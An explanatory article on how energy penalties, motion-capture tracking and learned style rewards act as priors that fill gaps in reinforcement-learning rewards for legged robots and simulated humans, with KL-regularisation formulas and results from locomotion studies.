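# How Priors Supply the Constraints a Reward Function Leaves Out: Energy Penalties, Motion Capture and Learned Style Rewards

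## What a task reward leaves out, and what a prior can supply

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a score based on a set rule, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use this method to teach simulated bodies and legged robots to move. The scoring rule often covers little more than the task, such as moving forward at a given speed, so agents can learn to move in ways people would not accept. Engineers can add the missing requirements to the score one at a time. They can also add a prior, a preference among behaviours that does not depend on the task. Three priors recur in work on locomotion: a penalty on energy use, a score for following one recorded motion, and a learned score for moving in the general style of a set of recordings.

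### States, actions and rewards

In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) used a typical set-up to train simulated humans, dogs and a tyrannosaur. At each time step, thirty times a second, the agent observes a state, which for a simulated body includes where each limb is relative to the pelvis, how it is turned and how fast it is moving. The agent then picks an action, here a set of target positions for the joints, which simple controllers convert into forces. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps each state to a probability for every possible action. After each action, the simulator computes the next state and a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for slightly less.

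The reward is the only way for the designers' wishes to reach the policy. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) gave a four-legged robot a task reward with two weighted terms. One is exp(−velocity error), which equals 1 when the body moves at exactly the commanded velocity and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows. The other does the same for turning. Neither term measures how the legs move, so a trot, a limp and a shuffle that carry the body at the same velocity all earn the same score.

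A reward of this sort is underspecified because several very different behaviours satisfy it equally well, and some of them are unacceptable. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that agents optimise only what the reward contains, so a designer has to specify what to do and also the much larger space of what not to do. In the paper's example, a woman sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to add that it should not break the vase on the way. People leave out such unstated constraints because the world around them normally satisfies them already, which is why Shah and colleagues try to infer the preferences from the surroundings.

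A speed command leaves much of a quadruped's gait undetermined. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026), a policy chose among several gaits at the same four commanded speeds while the experimenters varied an additional criterion. The bound, in which the front legs land together and then the hind legs, kept contact forces low but was not the best gait for tracking velocity. When the experimenters rewarded quantities that engineers normally try to keep small, such as vertical oscillation, the policy often chose the pronk, in which all four feet push off at once.

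### Ties and higher scores

An unwanted behaviour can survive training for two different reasons. It may tie with the behaviour people wanted, or it may beat it.

In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with rewards that a language model had helped to write. In one set of trials, they prescribed no gait. Two of the resulting policies stayed upright and kept their average speed within 15% of the command in every test, so a calm walk could not have scored higher on the success measure. Yet both policies used a bound-like gait at all speeds. Even at 0.3 metres per second, a slow stroll, the legs moved at a high cadence and the body bobbed up and down, a motion that Atasever and colleagues call "visibly unnatural".

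Policies trained to maximise expected return collapse onto a small subset of the available solutions, even when many are of comparable quality. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces this to the objective itself rather than to poor exploration, the usual explanation. So when several gaits earn the same reward, training will generally settle on a few of them, and no term in the reward makes those the gaits people would have picked.

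In the other case, the unwanted behaviour earns more reward. Escontrela and colleagues report that a robot trained on their task reward alone moved by vibrating its legs, and that it kept closer to the commanded speed at all four speeds tested than one trained with a prior from dog recordings. At a command of 1.2 metres per second, the vibrating robot averaged 1.22 and the other averaged 1.11. The comparison slightly favours the vibrating robot, since the other was trading speed against style, but the task reward measures only how closely a robot follows the commanded speed, and the vibrating robot did that better.

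When a robot learns the wrong behaviour, it can be hard to tell whether the reward favoured that behaviour or training failed to find a better one. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) describes a robot modelled on the slab-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*. When the reward for heading dominated, the robot learned a twisting, frog-like hop towards the goal. The designers then tried to make it roll by having the reward for spin dominate, but it rocked in place. Rocking may have scored higher than rolling, or it may only have been easier to find. The robot rolled once the designers locked its outer joints at 90 degrees, which turned it into a rimless wheel.

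Any preference, however slight, is enough to break a tie between behaviours that score equally, but if the unwanted behaviour scores higher, the preference against it must be larger than the difference in score.

### What makes something a prior

Peng and colleagues split the reward into what the character should do and how it should do it. The "how" comes from what they call a motion prior, an estimate of how natural a movement is that makes no reference to the goal. One such prior can in principle serve many tasks, and several can give the same task different styles. (They concede that the separation is imperfect, because part of the training data for the prior comes from a policy that is busy with some particular task.)

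An explicit objective specifies a property of the motion, such as an upright torso or diagonal legs that land together. Engineers can inspect such a term and check whether the robot satisfies it. But the term covers only what somebody thought to include, and a trained policy may still fail to satisfy it. When Atasever and colleagues prescribed gaits for each range of speeds, one of their policies tracked every commanded speed and bounded at high speed as intended, but failed to reproduce several of the slower gaits.

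The energy penalty doesn't fit neatly into this division. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, used a reward made of a term for forward motion, a bonus for staying upright, and an energy term weighted by 0.04. The energy term is minus the sum, over twelve motors, of each motor's torque times its joint's velocity. It is as explicit as any other term in the reward, so one could reasonably dispute calling it a prior. The argument for calling it one is that it is general and includes none of the constraints it ends up enforcing. Fu and colleagues monitored five quantities that engineers commonly penalise by hand, including foot slip, joint speed and changes in torque. All five fell during training, though the reward contained none of them.

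Low energy use does not necessarily make movement look natural. Among the methods Atasever and colleagues tested without a prescribed gait, the two frantic policies had the lowest cost of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) at most speeds.

### A formula for weighing prior against reward

There is a standard way to make "preference held before the task" exact. Let y stand for a whole behaviour, such as a gait, and let π₀(y) be the probability that a reference policy gives it. The reference policy is the prior. The KL divergence of a new policy π from π₀ is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the behaviours that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours things that π₀ makes improbable. Training then maximises

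expected reward − β × KL(π from π₀),

where β is a positive number that sets the price of departing from the reference.

The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where R(y) is the reward for y and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a derivation of a few lines. Write the objective as a sum over behaviours, add a multiplier λ for the condition that probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero. The result is R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0. Since λ is the same for every y, log π(y) must equal log π₀(y) plus R(y)/β plus a constant, and exponentiating gives the formula.

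According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Todorov and Kappen independently derived this result in control theory in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models later rediscovered it largely on their own. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it as Bayes' rule, where π₀ is the prior belief, exp(R/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π\* is the posterior.

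What matters most here is the comparison of two behaviours a and b. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β).

If a and b earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so their odds stay the same as under the prior for any value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat this as a defect, because a correct but unusual answer from a language model never becomes more likely relative to a correct and common one. For a robot that can walk at the same speed in many ways, this property is most of the prior's appeal. A behaviour with a prior probability of exactly zero stays at zero under any finite reward, and locking a robot's joints amounts to a prior of this kind.

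### How well the three priors fit

None of the three locomotion priors is literally a KL penalty, but each resembles one.

An energy penalty can act as a negative log-probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats the exponential of the reward as a probability and notes that any uneven prior over actions can go into the reward without loss. The same step works in reverse. Subtracting a penalty αE from the reward, where E is energy, has the same effect as a reference policy in which the probability of a motion is proportional to exp(−αE/β), which makes high-energy motions improbable from the start. The match is exact for a linear system with random noise, where *Optimal Control Costs of Brain State Transitions in Linear Stochastic Systems* equates the KL divergence between controlled and uncontrolled motion with half the expected squared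 control input, scaled by the noise. The reference policy there is the uncontrolled system. For legged robots this is an analogy, because they are far from linear and Fu and colleagues penalise torque times joint velocity rather than a squared input.

A tracking reward corresponds to a very narrow prior. Peng and colleagues describe the usual version as measuring the error between the body's pose and a single target pose at each moment. If the prior is a bell curve centred on the recorded pose, its logarithm falls with the squared distance from that pose, which is a tracking penalty up to scale. Nearly all the probability then lies along one path, so the prior treats a departure that the task requires as being as improbable as a fall.

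A learned style reward is meant to measure how probable a movement is under a whole collection of recordings, but nobody can write that probability down. For one direction of the KL divergence, the reward that moves a policy towards a target distribution is the log of the target's probability minus the log of the policy's own. *MaD-RL* (2026) uses this reward directly because its target is known. When the target is unknown, a discriminator, a network trained to tell recorded motion from the agent's, can estimate the ratio of the two probabilities from samples. *AMP* follows this idea but trains its discriminator with a different loss and passes the output through a formula that keeps the style reward between 0 and 1. This bound weakens the prior, because a log-probability can fall without limit, whereas with the weight of 0.5 that Peng and colleagues used, even the least natural movement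 loses only 0.5 in reward per step.

In practice, adding a penalty or a style score to the reward and maximising the sum, with no KL term, yields only the behaviour that the formula makes most probable, not the formula's full distribution over behaviours. The formula therefore identifies the optimal behaviour, and its odds are best read as a measure of how far that behaviour is ahead of the alternatives.

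### A worked example

Suppose the prior favours a natural gait over a vibrating gait by 99 to 1, and the vibrating gait earns 0.05 more reward. A gap of that size is plausible. Escontrela and colleagues measured both robots' average speeds at a commanded speed of 1.2 metres per second, and their velocity term gives about 0.98 for the vibrating robot and 0.91 for the natural one, before weighting. The final odds in favour of the natural gait are 99 divided by exp(0.05/β).

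| β | exp(0.05/β) | Final odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | natural gait, 60 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.72 | natural gait, 36 to 1 |
| 0.0109 | 99 | even |
| 0.01 | 148 | vibrating gait, 3 to 2 |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10²¹ | vibrating gait, 5 × 10¹⁹ to 1 |

If the two gaits earned the same reward, every row would show 99 to 1 in favor of the natural gait. Because their rewards differ by 0.05, the preference flips at β = 0.05 / ln 99, or about 0.011, and below that point the prior quickly becomes irrelevant. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the same arithmetic in a small simulation with two high-reward solutions. They predicted a flip at a β of about 0.132, and the preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10. They describe 0.001, the β in the table's bottom row, as a commonly used setting.

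Keeping β high suppresses good departures from the prior as well as bad ones, because the formula depends only on the prior odds and the reward gap. An unfamiliar gait might really be better, say because it copes with a slope that no recorded animal climbed, and earn 0.05 more reward as a result. If the prior gives it the same 1-in-100 chance as the vibration, then at a β of 0.05 the familiar gait is favored over it by 36 to 1, the same odds as against the vibration.

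## Penalising energy in four-legged robots

An energy penalty is the easiest locomotion prior to build, since it needs no recordings and adds only one term to the reward. We can expect it to produce natural movement because animals tend to use the gait that takes the least energy.

### Energy and gait in horses

Hoyt and Taylor (1981), in *Gait and the Energetics of Locomotion in Horses*, measured the metabolic energy that ponies used at a range of speeds, including speeds at which a pony would normally have changed gait. The ponies switched gaits close to the speeds at which both gaits used the same energy, and a pony that stayed in a gait beyond its usual range used more energy than it needed to. Taylor (1985) reports in *Force Development During Sustained Locomotion* that horses moving freely also chose the speeds within each gait that used the least energy for the distance covered.

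Hoyt and Taylor did not measure the transition speeds rigorously, and Farley and Taylor (1991) later found evidence that the force on muscles and bones, rather than energy use, triggers the switch. Their ponies began to gallop while trotting still used less energy, and switched at a lower speed when carrying a load. *The energetics of the trot gallop transition* describes a more careful test, in which horses learned to hold a trot or a gallop outside its usual range while researchers measured their oxygen use. The horses trotted steadily up to an average of 5.09 metres per second, and trotting and galloping used the same amount of energy at an average of 5.11. On a 10% slope, both speeds fell to about 4.4. Energy use therefore predicts well where the steady trot ends. It doesn't fully explain the switch, because over a range of about 0.6 metres per second the horses kept going back to a trot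 even though galloping used less energy and put less force on their limbs.

Something similar seems to hold for machines. Robohub's *Robotic gaits to save energy* (2018) describes how David Remy's team at the University of Michigan used a computer to search for the way to move a simulated legged robot a given distance with the least energy. The team did not specify any gaits, but for four-legged models the search produced walking, trotting and galloping as the speed rose.

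The horse studies measured metabolic energy, whereas a robot's penalty usually counts mechanical power. In animals the two can differ greatly. By Taylor's figures, a 10-gram animal about to break into a gallop burns 32 times as much power as its muscles deliver, while a 100-kilogram animal burns only 0.59 times what its muscles deliver, which is possible because tendons store energy and return it. Taylor concluded that metabolic energy use depends on how quickly muscles must develop force, not on the work they do. Usherwood (2019), in *An extension to the collisional model of the energetic cost of support*, finds the trot puzzling because landing two feet at nearly the same time appears to demand mechanical work that an animal could avoid by spreading out its footfalls. The horse data make an energy penalty reasonable to try in a robot, but they don't predict which gait will result from minimising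 mechanical power.

### A reward with three terms

Fu and colleagues tried it on the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot made by Unitree. Let v be the robot's forward speed, v\* the target speed, u its sideways speed and ω its turning rate. Let P be the total power of the twelve motors. The reward at each step is

r = −20|v − v\*| − u² − ω² − 0.04P + 20v\*.

The first three terms reward walking straight at the target speed, the fourth is the energy penalty, and the last is a bonus for staying upright.

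The bonus may look arbitrary, but it has a neat effect. For a robot moving straight ahead at or below the target speed, |v − v\*| equals v\* − v, so the bonus cancels the target and leaves

r = 20v − 0.04P = v × (20 − 0.04E),

where E is P/v, the energy used per metre. A robot that stands still scores zero. Moving is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 500 joules per metre, and any motion more wasteful than that is worse than standing. This fits what happened in training. By about the 500th of 15,000 rounds the robot had learned to stand still using very little energy, and only afterwards did it start to move forward.

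The formula also shows that the energy penalty was small. The trained policies used about 31, 41 and 91 units of energy per metre at the three target speeds. If those units are joules, the penalty removed 6%, 8% and 18% of the reward the robot could have earned. The penalty therefore changed the gait without dominating the reward, as one would expect if the good and bad gaits earned nearly the same reward without it.

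The policy received the joint angles and velocities, the roll and pitch of the body, and whether each foot was touching the ground. It produced target angles for the twelve joints a hundred times a second. Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds (0.375, 0.9 and 1.5 metres per second), using the same reward weights for all three. A training run took 1.5 billion time steps, or about a day on a single graphics card.

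### Walk, trot and bounce

A different gait emerged at each speed. At the lowest speed, the robot walked, setting its feet down one at a time. At the middle speed, it trotted, with diagonally opposite feet landing together. At the highest speed, it bounced, with all four feet landing at about the same time, and spent roughly half of each cycle in the air. Fu and colleagues group this bounce with the canter and gallop of animals, but that is a loose grouping. The robot galloped for the first few seconds, then settled into something closer to a pronk.

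| Target speed (m/s) | Gait | Energy per metre, learned policy | Energy per metre, model-predictive controller | Froude number, robot | Sheep | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | walk | 30.7 | 87.0 | 0.059 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | trot | 41.2 | 77.2 | 0.316 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 | 1.110 | 1.10 | 1.70 |

The model-predictive controller in the table uses a model of the body to plan the forces on the feet a short time ahead, and it follows a footfall pattern that the engineers fix beforehand. Fu and colleagues used it to run each gait at many speeds and compare the energy required. The resulting curves resembled those of Hoyt and Taylor, with walking requiring the least energy at low speeds, then trotting and then bouncing as the speed rose. Each learned policy used the gait that required the least energy at its speed. The learned policies also used less energy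 than the controller, by 65% for the walk and 47% for the trot, but only 3% for the bounce. The comparison favours learning somewhat, because the controller does nothing to save energy when it swings a leg forward.

The Froude number is used to compare gaits across animals of different sizes. It is v²/(gh), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height, and animals of similar build tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's three values are very close to those of sheep. But the number depends only on speed and leg length, and the experimenters chose the speeds. The animal figures also mark the boundaries between gaits, whereas the robot's come from the middle of a gait. The match therefore shows that the robot walks, trots and bounces at roughly the speeds expected of a sheep with legs of that length, but not that it would change gait where a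 sheep does.

The policies also worked on the physical robot without further training, using a module that estimated conditions such as friction and payload from the robot's recent movements. The feet landed in the same order as in simulation. The average speeds were 0.396, 0.914 and 1.714 metres per second, so the robot overshot the highest target by 14%. It could walk and trot with two bottles of water strapped to its back, a heavier load than any in training. Nobody tested the bounce with this load, because the operator had to be able to grab the robot. The energy figures all come from simulation.

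### Penalties that nobody had to write

The most important result for the question of unstated constraints is that the five usual hand-made penalties (on torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and action size) fell even though none of them was in the reward.

Power is torque times joint speed, so a robot that reduces its power will usually reduce at least one of the two. Foot slip doesn't appear in that formula, but there is a physical reason for it to fall as well. Over one full stride at a steady speed on level ground, the body ends with as much kinetic and potential energy as it began with, so the net work of the motors must equal the energy lost through sliding feet, hard landings and friction in the joints. A penalty on net work therefore also penalises slipping and stamping, without a separate term for either.

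When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, the robot tapped its feet at high frequency at all three target speeds, and in one case it fell after four seconds. Such rapid movements can burn out a real robot's motors. The energy term therefore prevented a behaviour that the rest of the reward allowed, and needed no rule about step frequency to do so. The falling curves are weaker evidence that energy can replace the five penalties altogether, since they don't show whether a direct penalty would have reduced each quantity further.

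### What the terrain and the limits contributed

Both the short reward and the training terrain shaped the gait. Fu and colleagues trained on slightly bumpy ground even for the gaits they call flat-terrain. When they used perfectly flat ground and kept the energy term, all 10 training runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits, with the body tilted to one side or the other.

The bumps replaced reward terms that other engineers write by hand, such as a reward for lifting the feet high enough. On a flat floor, lifting a foot uses energy with no benefit, so the energy penalty discourages it, but a robot that drags its feet on bumpy ground trips. The training ground is therefore part of the prior. With rougher ground and wider variation in friction and payload, the same reward produced an irregular walk, which the robot used to cross rocks and loose planks.

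Fu and colleagues also restricted the target angles to a narrow range around the robot's standing pose, a detail that appears only in the paper's appendix. The range was about 9 degrees either way for the sideways hip joint and 23 degrees for the other hip joint and the knee. The restriction was meant to speed up learning, but it also meant that the policy could not command a gait with very different leg positions. Like locking a joint, it gave target angles outside the range a prior probability of zero.

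They also ended a run early if the body dropped below 28 centimetres, rolled by more than 23 degrees or pitched by more than about 11. A robot that tilted too far lost all the reward it would have earned in the rest of the run, including the bonus for staying upright, so the rule strongly favoured a level body regardless of energy use. Fu and colleagues tested training without the energy term and without the bumps, but they report no such test for the joint limits or the tilt rule. It is therefore hard to say how much of the natural appearance came from these.

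The energy term also failed to produce all three gaits in one policy. When Fu and colleagues trained a single policy on randomly chosen target speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds, where trotting wastes energy. They attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation. To fix it, they had a new policy imitate the three single-speed policies for the first half of training, gradually reducing the weight on imitation, and then trained it on the reward alone. The new policy learned to bounce only because it had an example to copy, so the energy penalty here relied on a second prior, much like a recorded motion.

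### How to count energy

Fu and colleagues counted power with its sign. Power is positive when a motor drives a joint in the direction it is already moving and negative when the motor brakes the joint, so braking reduces the total penalty. Over a steady stride this can't yield unlimited reward, for the reason given above, but it does leave some wasteful movement unpenalised. If a joint takes in 10 watts during half of each stride and gives back 10 watts during the other half, the signed total is zero, so the robot could swing a leg back and forth in the air with no penalty except for energy lost to friction. Tapping the ground would still be penalised, because the robot loses some energy at each landing.

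*Physical Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that the motors in current four-legged robots typically dissipate energy when they brake, so it counts only positive power, which gives the joint in the example an average of 5 watts. In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) take the absolute value of each joint's power, which gives 10 watts and penalises braking as heavily as driving. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), an earlier attempt to penalise a quadruped's energy use, sums the signed power of all the motors and takes the absolute value of the total, so one motor's braking can still offset another's positive power at the same instant.

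None of these measures counts the energy a motor uses to hold a joint still under load. The joint's velocity is zero, so its mechanical power is zero, yet the motor draws current and heats up. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) warns that mechanical power can underestimate the current drawn from the battery for this reason. To correct for this, Jia, Roche and How (2026), in *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, added 0.3 times the squared torque to the positive power of each joint, so holding a steady 10 newton-metres counts as 30 watts.

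Arm, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Learning-Based Control of a Legged Robot in Multiple Gravity Environments*, built a similar measure from the properties of their motors and checked it against the power supply of a real robot. One policy had hand-made penalties on squared torque, changes in action and joint acceleration. In the other, a single power term replaced all three. At 0.4 metres per second, the second policy needed 23.4 watts to walk, about 7 watts (23%) less than the first. The robot draws another 77 watts before its motors do anything. Both policies kept penalties on hard foot landings, unwanted contacts and joint limits, so the power term replaced only some of the usual hand-made terms.

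Signed power is therefore a poor estimate of what a robot draws from its battery, although it still penalised the behaviour that Fu and colleagues wanted to eliminate. For saving electricity, it is better to penalise positive power plus a term for heat.

### Energy penalties after 2021

Liang and colleagues wanted one policy to produce several gaits without imitation. They found the reward of Fu and colleagues unstable across speeds, partly because its penalties have no lower bound and partly because power varies so much with speed. Fu and colleagues' figures imply that their robot uses about twelve times as much power to bounce as to walk, so a penalty weight that suits one gait is wrong for the other. Liang and colleagues divided the absolute power by the speed of travel and converted the result to a score between 0 and 1. For straight-line motion the score is exp(−E/1000), with E in joules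 per metre, so a gait that uses 100 joules per metre scores 0.90 and one that uses 200 scores 0.82.

With this term, a single policy for Unitree's Go1 robot walked at the lowest speeds, trotted from about 1.1 metres per second, and above 1.7 used a flying trot, in which all four feet briefly leave the ground. Without it, the robot bounced at every speed. When the experimenters raised the weight on energy by half, the robot stopped moving when commanded to go faster than 1.9 metres per second. They concede that energy alone is "usually insufficient", and add terms for collisions, abrupt actions and the tilt of the body. Because they changed the sign convention, the division by speed and the shape of the reward all at once, it is unclear which change made the difference.

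Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, made the most systematic attempt to separate the effect of the energy penalty from the effects of the other parts of the training setup. Their reward contains only speed tracking and a penalty on absolute power. Limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, abrupt actions and body tilt are enforced separately, by cutting the robot's future reward when it exceeds them. The policy also receives a map of the ground ahead. They removed one part at a time and trained each version 12 times.

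Adding the energy penalty changed the robot's gait from a bound to a trot and cut its cost of transport from 1.18 to 0.28. A conventional reward with hand-made gait terms gave a cost of transport of 0.64 and handled terrain of about the same difficulty. When the experimenters combined the energy penalty with rules about how many feet should be in the air and for how long, the robot went back to bounding and its cost of transport rose to 0.43, so here the hand-made rules kept the robot from finding the more efficient gait.

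The other removals show how much the energy penalty depends on the rest of the training setup. Without the limits, the robot exploited inaccuracies in the simulator and broke at least one limit in more than half of all time steps. Its cost of transport rose to 1.53, higher than with no energy penalty. Without the map, it learned to hold one leg far out in front to feel for obstacles. Kordos and colleagues present the limits as hardware requirements rather than gait preferences. That is fair for torque, but one of the limits keeps the body within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of level, which is a tighter version of the tilt rule that Fu and colleagues used.

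An energy penalty can also fail when it is moved to a different robot. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied a reward like that of Liang and colleagues to the larger AlienGo robot, with the energy penalty at half the weight that had worked on the Go1. The policy saved so much effort that the robot sank into a crouch and its motors could not hold it up. So they first trained a policy to follow commands for step frequency, body height, leg timing and other features of a gait, using hand-written rewards for each. They then trained a second policy to choose those commands to save energy. The robot paced at low speeds, moving both legs on the same side together, and trotted at higher ones. Using the energy penalty only to choose among workable gaits makes it safer, but defining those gaits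 requires hand-written rewards again.

| Work | Energy term | Low speed | Higher speeds | Without the energy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | signed power | walk | trot, then bounce | rapid tapping |
| Liang and colleagues | absolute power per distance | walk | trot, then flying trot | bouncing |
| Kordos and colleagues | absolute power | trot | trot | bounding |
| Issa and colleagues | absolute power per distance, over a menu of gaits | pace | trot | cost of transport at least ten times higher |

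In every case in the last column of the table, adding an energy term removes tapping, bouncing or bounding, or greatly reduces the energy needed to move. The resulting gait depends on the robot, the penalty formula and the training set-up. Kordos and colleagues suggest that their robot never walks because their penalty isn't divided by distance.

The gait that emerges from training also does not necessarily use the least energy. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, the experimenters imposed eleven gaits and measured each on seven kinds of terrain. The trot, the usual result of training on flat ground, used the least energy in only about a quarter of the combinations of speed and terrain. Walks, the amble and the pace generally used less on easy ground, as did bounds and gallops across wide gaps. A policy with no imposed gait did not use the least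 energy in most cases, although its reward did not target energy specifically. When the experimenters trained the choice of gait together with the control of the legs, the policy typically settled on a single gait without exploring the others. An energy penalty can only favour a gait that the policy has tried during training. The paper also cites evidence that avoiding falls may drive changes of gait on difficult ground more than saving energy does. If so, an energy penalty would be the wrong prior there even if the policy explored every gait.

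Researchers still use hand-written gait terms. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) attributes a natural gait to a reward for footfall timing, and puts large weights on lifting the feet and keeping them in the air. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) uses signed power, but only as one of many penalties, including one on squared torque and one that applies whenever all four feet are off the ground. That last term would penalise both the bounce and the flying trot, the gaits that energy penalties produced at high speed.

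## Penalising effort in human-like bodies

An energy penalty is harder to use with two-legged bodies than with four-legged ones. If the penalty is weak, the agent still learns a jerky, wasteful gait, but a penalty strong enough to rule out that gait often stops the agent from learning to walk at all. Fu and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their four-legged robot, which stood still for a while before it began to move. A four-legged body can try a small step at little risk, but a two-legged body that tries one will usually fall and lose the reward for staying upright.

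### Assistance during training

Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, worked on this problem for animated characters. Earlier researchers had usually given energy a low weight for fear of spoiling the main task, so the term did little to stop characters from using excessive force. Yu and colleagues wanted a high weight and no recorded motion. Leaving out the penalties for leaning and for drifting sideways, their reward at each step is

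r = b − w₁|v − v\*| − w₂‖a‖,

where b is a bonus for not having fallen, v is the average speed over the last two seconds, v\* is the target speed, and ‖a‖ is the overall size of the joint torques. Because it counts torque and not power, this penalty also applies when a joint holds still under load.

Yu and colleagues set b to 4, w₁ to 3 and w₂ to 0.4 for a simplified two-legged character walking at 1 metre per second. When they cut w₂ to 0.1 and trained the character in the ordinary way, it learned a jerky walk that used about three times as much torque as the smooth walk their full method produced. These figures give a rough idea of the reward each behaviour earns per step.

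| Behaviour | Torque | Reward with w₂ = 0.4 | Reward with w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | small | at most 1.0 | at most 1.0 |
| Jerky walk | 5.96 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Smooth walk | 2.01 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The smooth walk gets the highest reward at either penalty weight, so the reward favours the right behaviour, but that behaviour is hard to find. Early in training, the gait is clumsy, and under the strong penalty a clumsy gait gets only slightly more reward than standing still, even before counting falls.

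Yu and colleagues therefore made the early stages of training easier. An invisible spring pulls the character's pelvis back when it drifts to one side, and a second force pushes it towards the target speed. This assistance starts strong and falls to zero, forming a curriculum, in which training begins with easier versions of the task. The torque penalty stays high throughout. In the faster of their two schedules, the assistance shrinks only when the character can keep its balance for at least six seconds and still earn 70% of the reward it earned with full assistance. The reward condition prevents a character from advancing through the curriculum by standing still.

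The type of help affects what the character learns. Yu and colleagues also tried preventing falls with walls on both sides of the character, which they gradually moved apart. The character learned to lean on a wall, leaned further as the gap widened, and eventually fell over.

### The mirror-symmetry loss

Characters trained by reinforcement learning often limp even when their bodies are perfectly symmetrical. To discourage this, Yu and colleagues added a second preference that has nothing to do with the task. If a character's pose is the mirror image of another pose, its action should be the mirror image too. They measured departures from this rule as

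L = Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − M(π(N(sᵢ)))‖²,

where π(s) is the policy's average action in state s, N swaps left and right in the state, M swaps them in the action, and the sum runs over the 20,000 states from each round of training. L is zero when the policy treats both sides alike. It depends directly on the policy and not on what happens in a run, so they added it to the training objective, with a weight of 4, and left the reward as it was.

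The rule applies to actions rather than poses, so it still allows an asymmetric gait when the situation is asymmetric. For example, a humanoid carrying a 10-kilogram weight in its right hand moved its left side more vigorously to compensate.

Without the assisting forces, the characters typically fell slowly or stood still, whether or not training included the mirror loss. With the forces but without the mirror loss, they learned to walk and run, but more slowly and with uneven gaits. For the biped's run, an index of the difference in average torque between the legs (zero when they match) was 0.50 without the mirror loss and 0.003 with it.

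The uneven walk also used about 50% more torque than the symmetrical one (2.98 against 2.01). The torque penalty therefore already favoured symmetry, but training still failed to find it. Here the extra prior helped the search rather than adding a constraint missing from the reward.

The motion still had some oddities. The humanoid swung its arms when running, which offsets the twist from the legs, but hardly swung them when walking. A four-legged character always trotted at 2 metres per second, but at 7 it either trotted or galloped, depending on the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Yu and colleagues adjusted the torque weight for each body and speed, between 0.15 and 0.4. They concede that the motion was not as good as the best animation based on recordings.

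### Realistic strength as a prior

When Yu and colleagues made the humanoid's legs much stronger, it hopped. They had set the torque limits by judgement, with one constant range for each joint. A person's limits are more complicated because many muscles cross more than one joint. For example, the ankle can produce less torque when the knee is bent.

In *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation*, Jiang, Van Wouwe and colleagues (2019) derived the torque limits from a standard model of the legs and torso with 92 muscle-tendon units. For a million random combinations of joint angles, joint speeds and torques, they computed the nearest torques the muscles could produce, then trained a neural network to reproduce the results. If a policy outputs a torque the muscles could not produce, the simulator applies the nearest possible one instead.

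A second network estimates effort. Many combinations of muscles can produce the same torque τ, so Jiang and colleagues assumed that people use the easiest one:

E = min Σⱼ fⱼaⱼ,

where aⱼ is the activation of muscle j, between 0 and 1, and fⱼ is its strength, so larger muscles cost more to activate. The minimum is over all activations that produce τ at the current joint angles and speeds. Unlike a plain torque penalty, this measure doesn't charge for force that muscles supply passively when they stretch.

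A jumping test shows the effect of the torque limits alone, because its only goal was height and it had no effort penalty. With a constant limit of 200 newton-metres per joint, the figure folded its knees and ankles unnaturally far and jumped to 1.6 metres. With the learned limits it reached 1.26 metres, almost the same as the 1.27 metres reached by a figure using the full muscle model. In one deep crouch, the figure with the constant limit used 163 newton-metres at the knee, where the learned limits allow about 102.

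For walking and running, Jiang and colleagues kept the assisting forces and the symmetry rule. With constant torque limits, the walking humanoid twisted from side to side and moved its ankles unnaturally fast. The learned limits kept its torques within human range, and the learned effort measure then gave it longer, slower strides with less twisting. When the weight on effort was low, the humanoid hopped even with realistic limits, and when the weight was very high, no version learned to walk.

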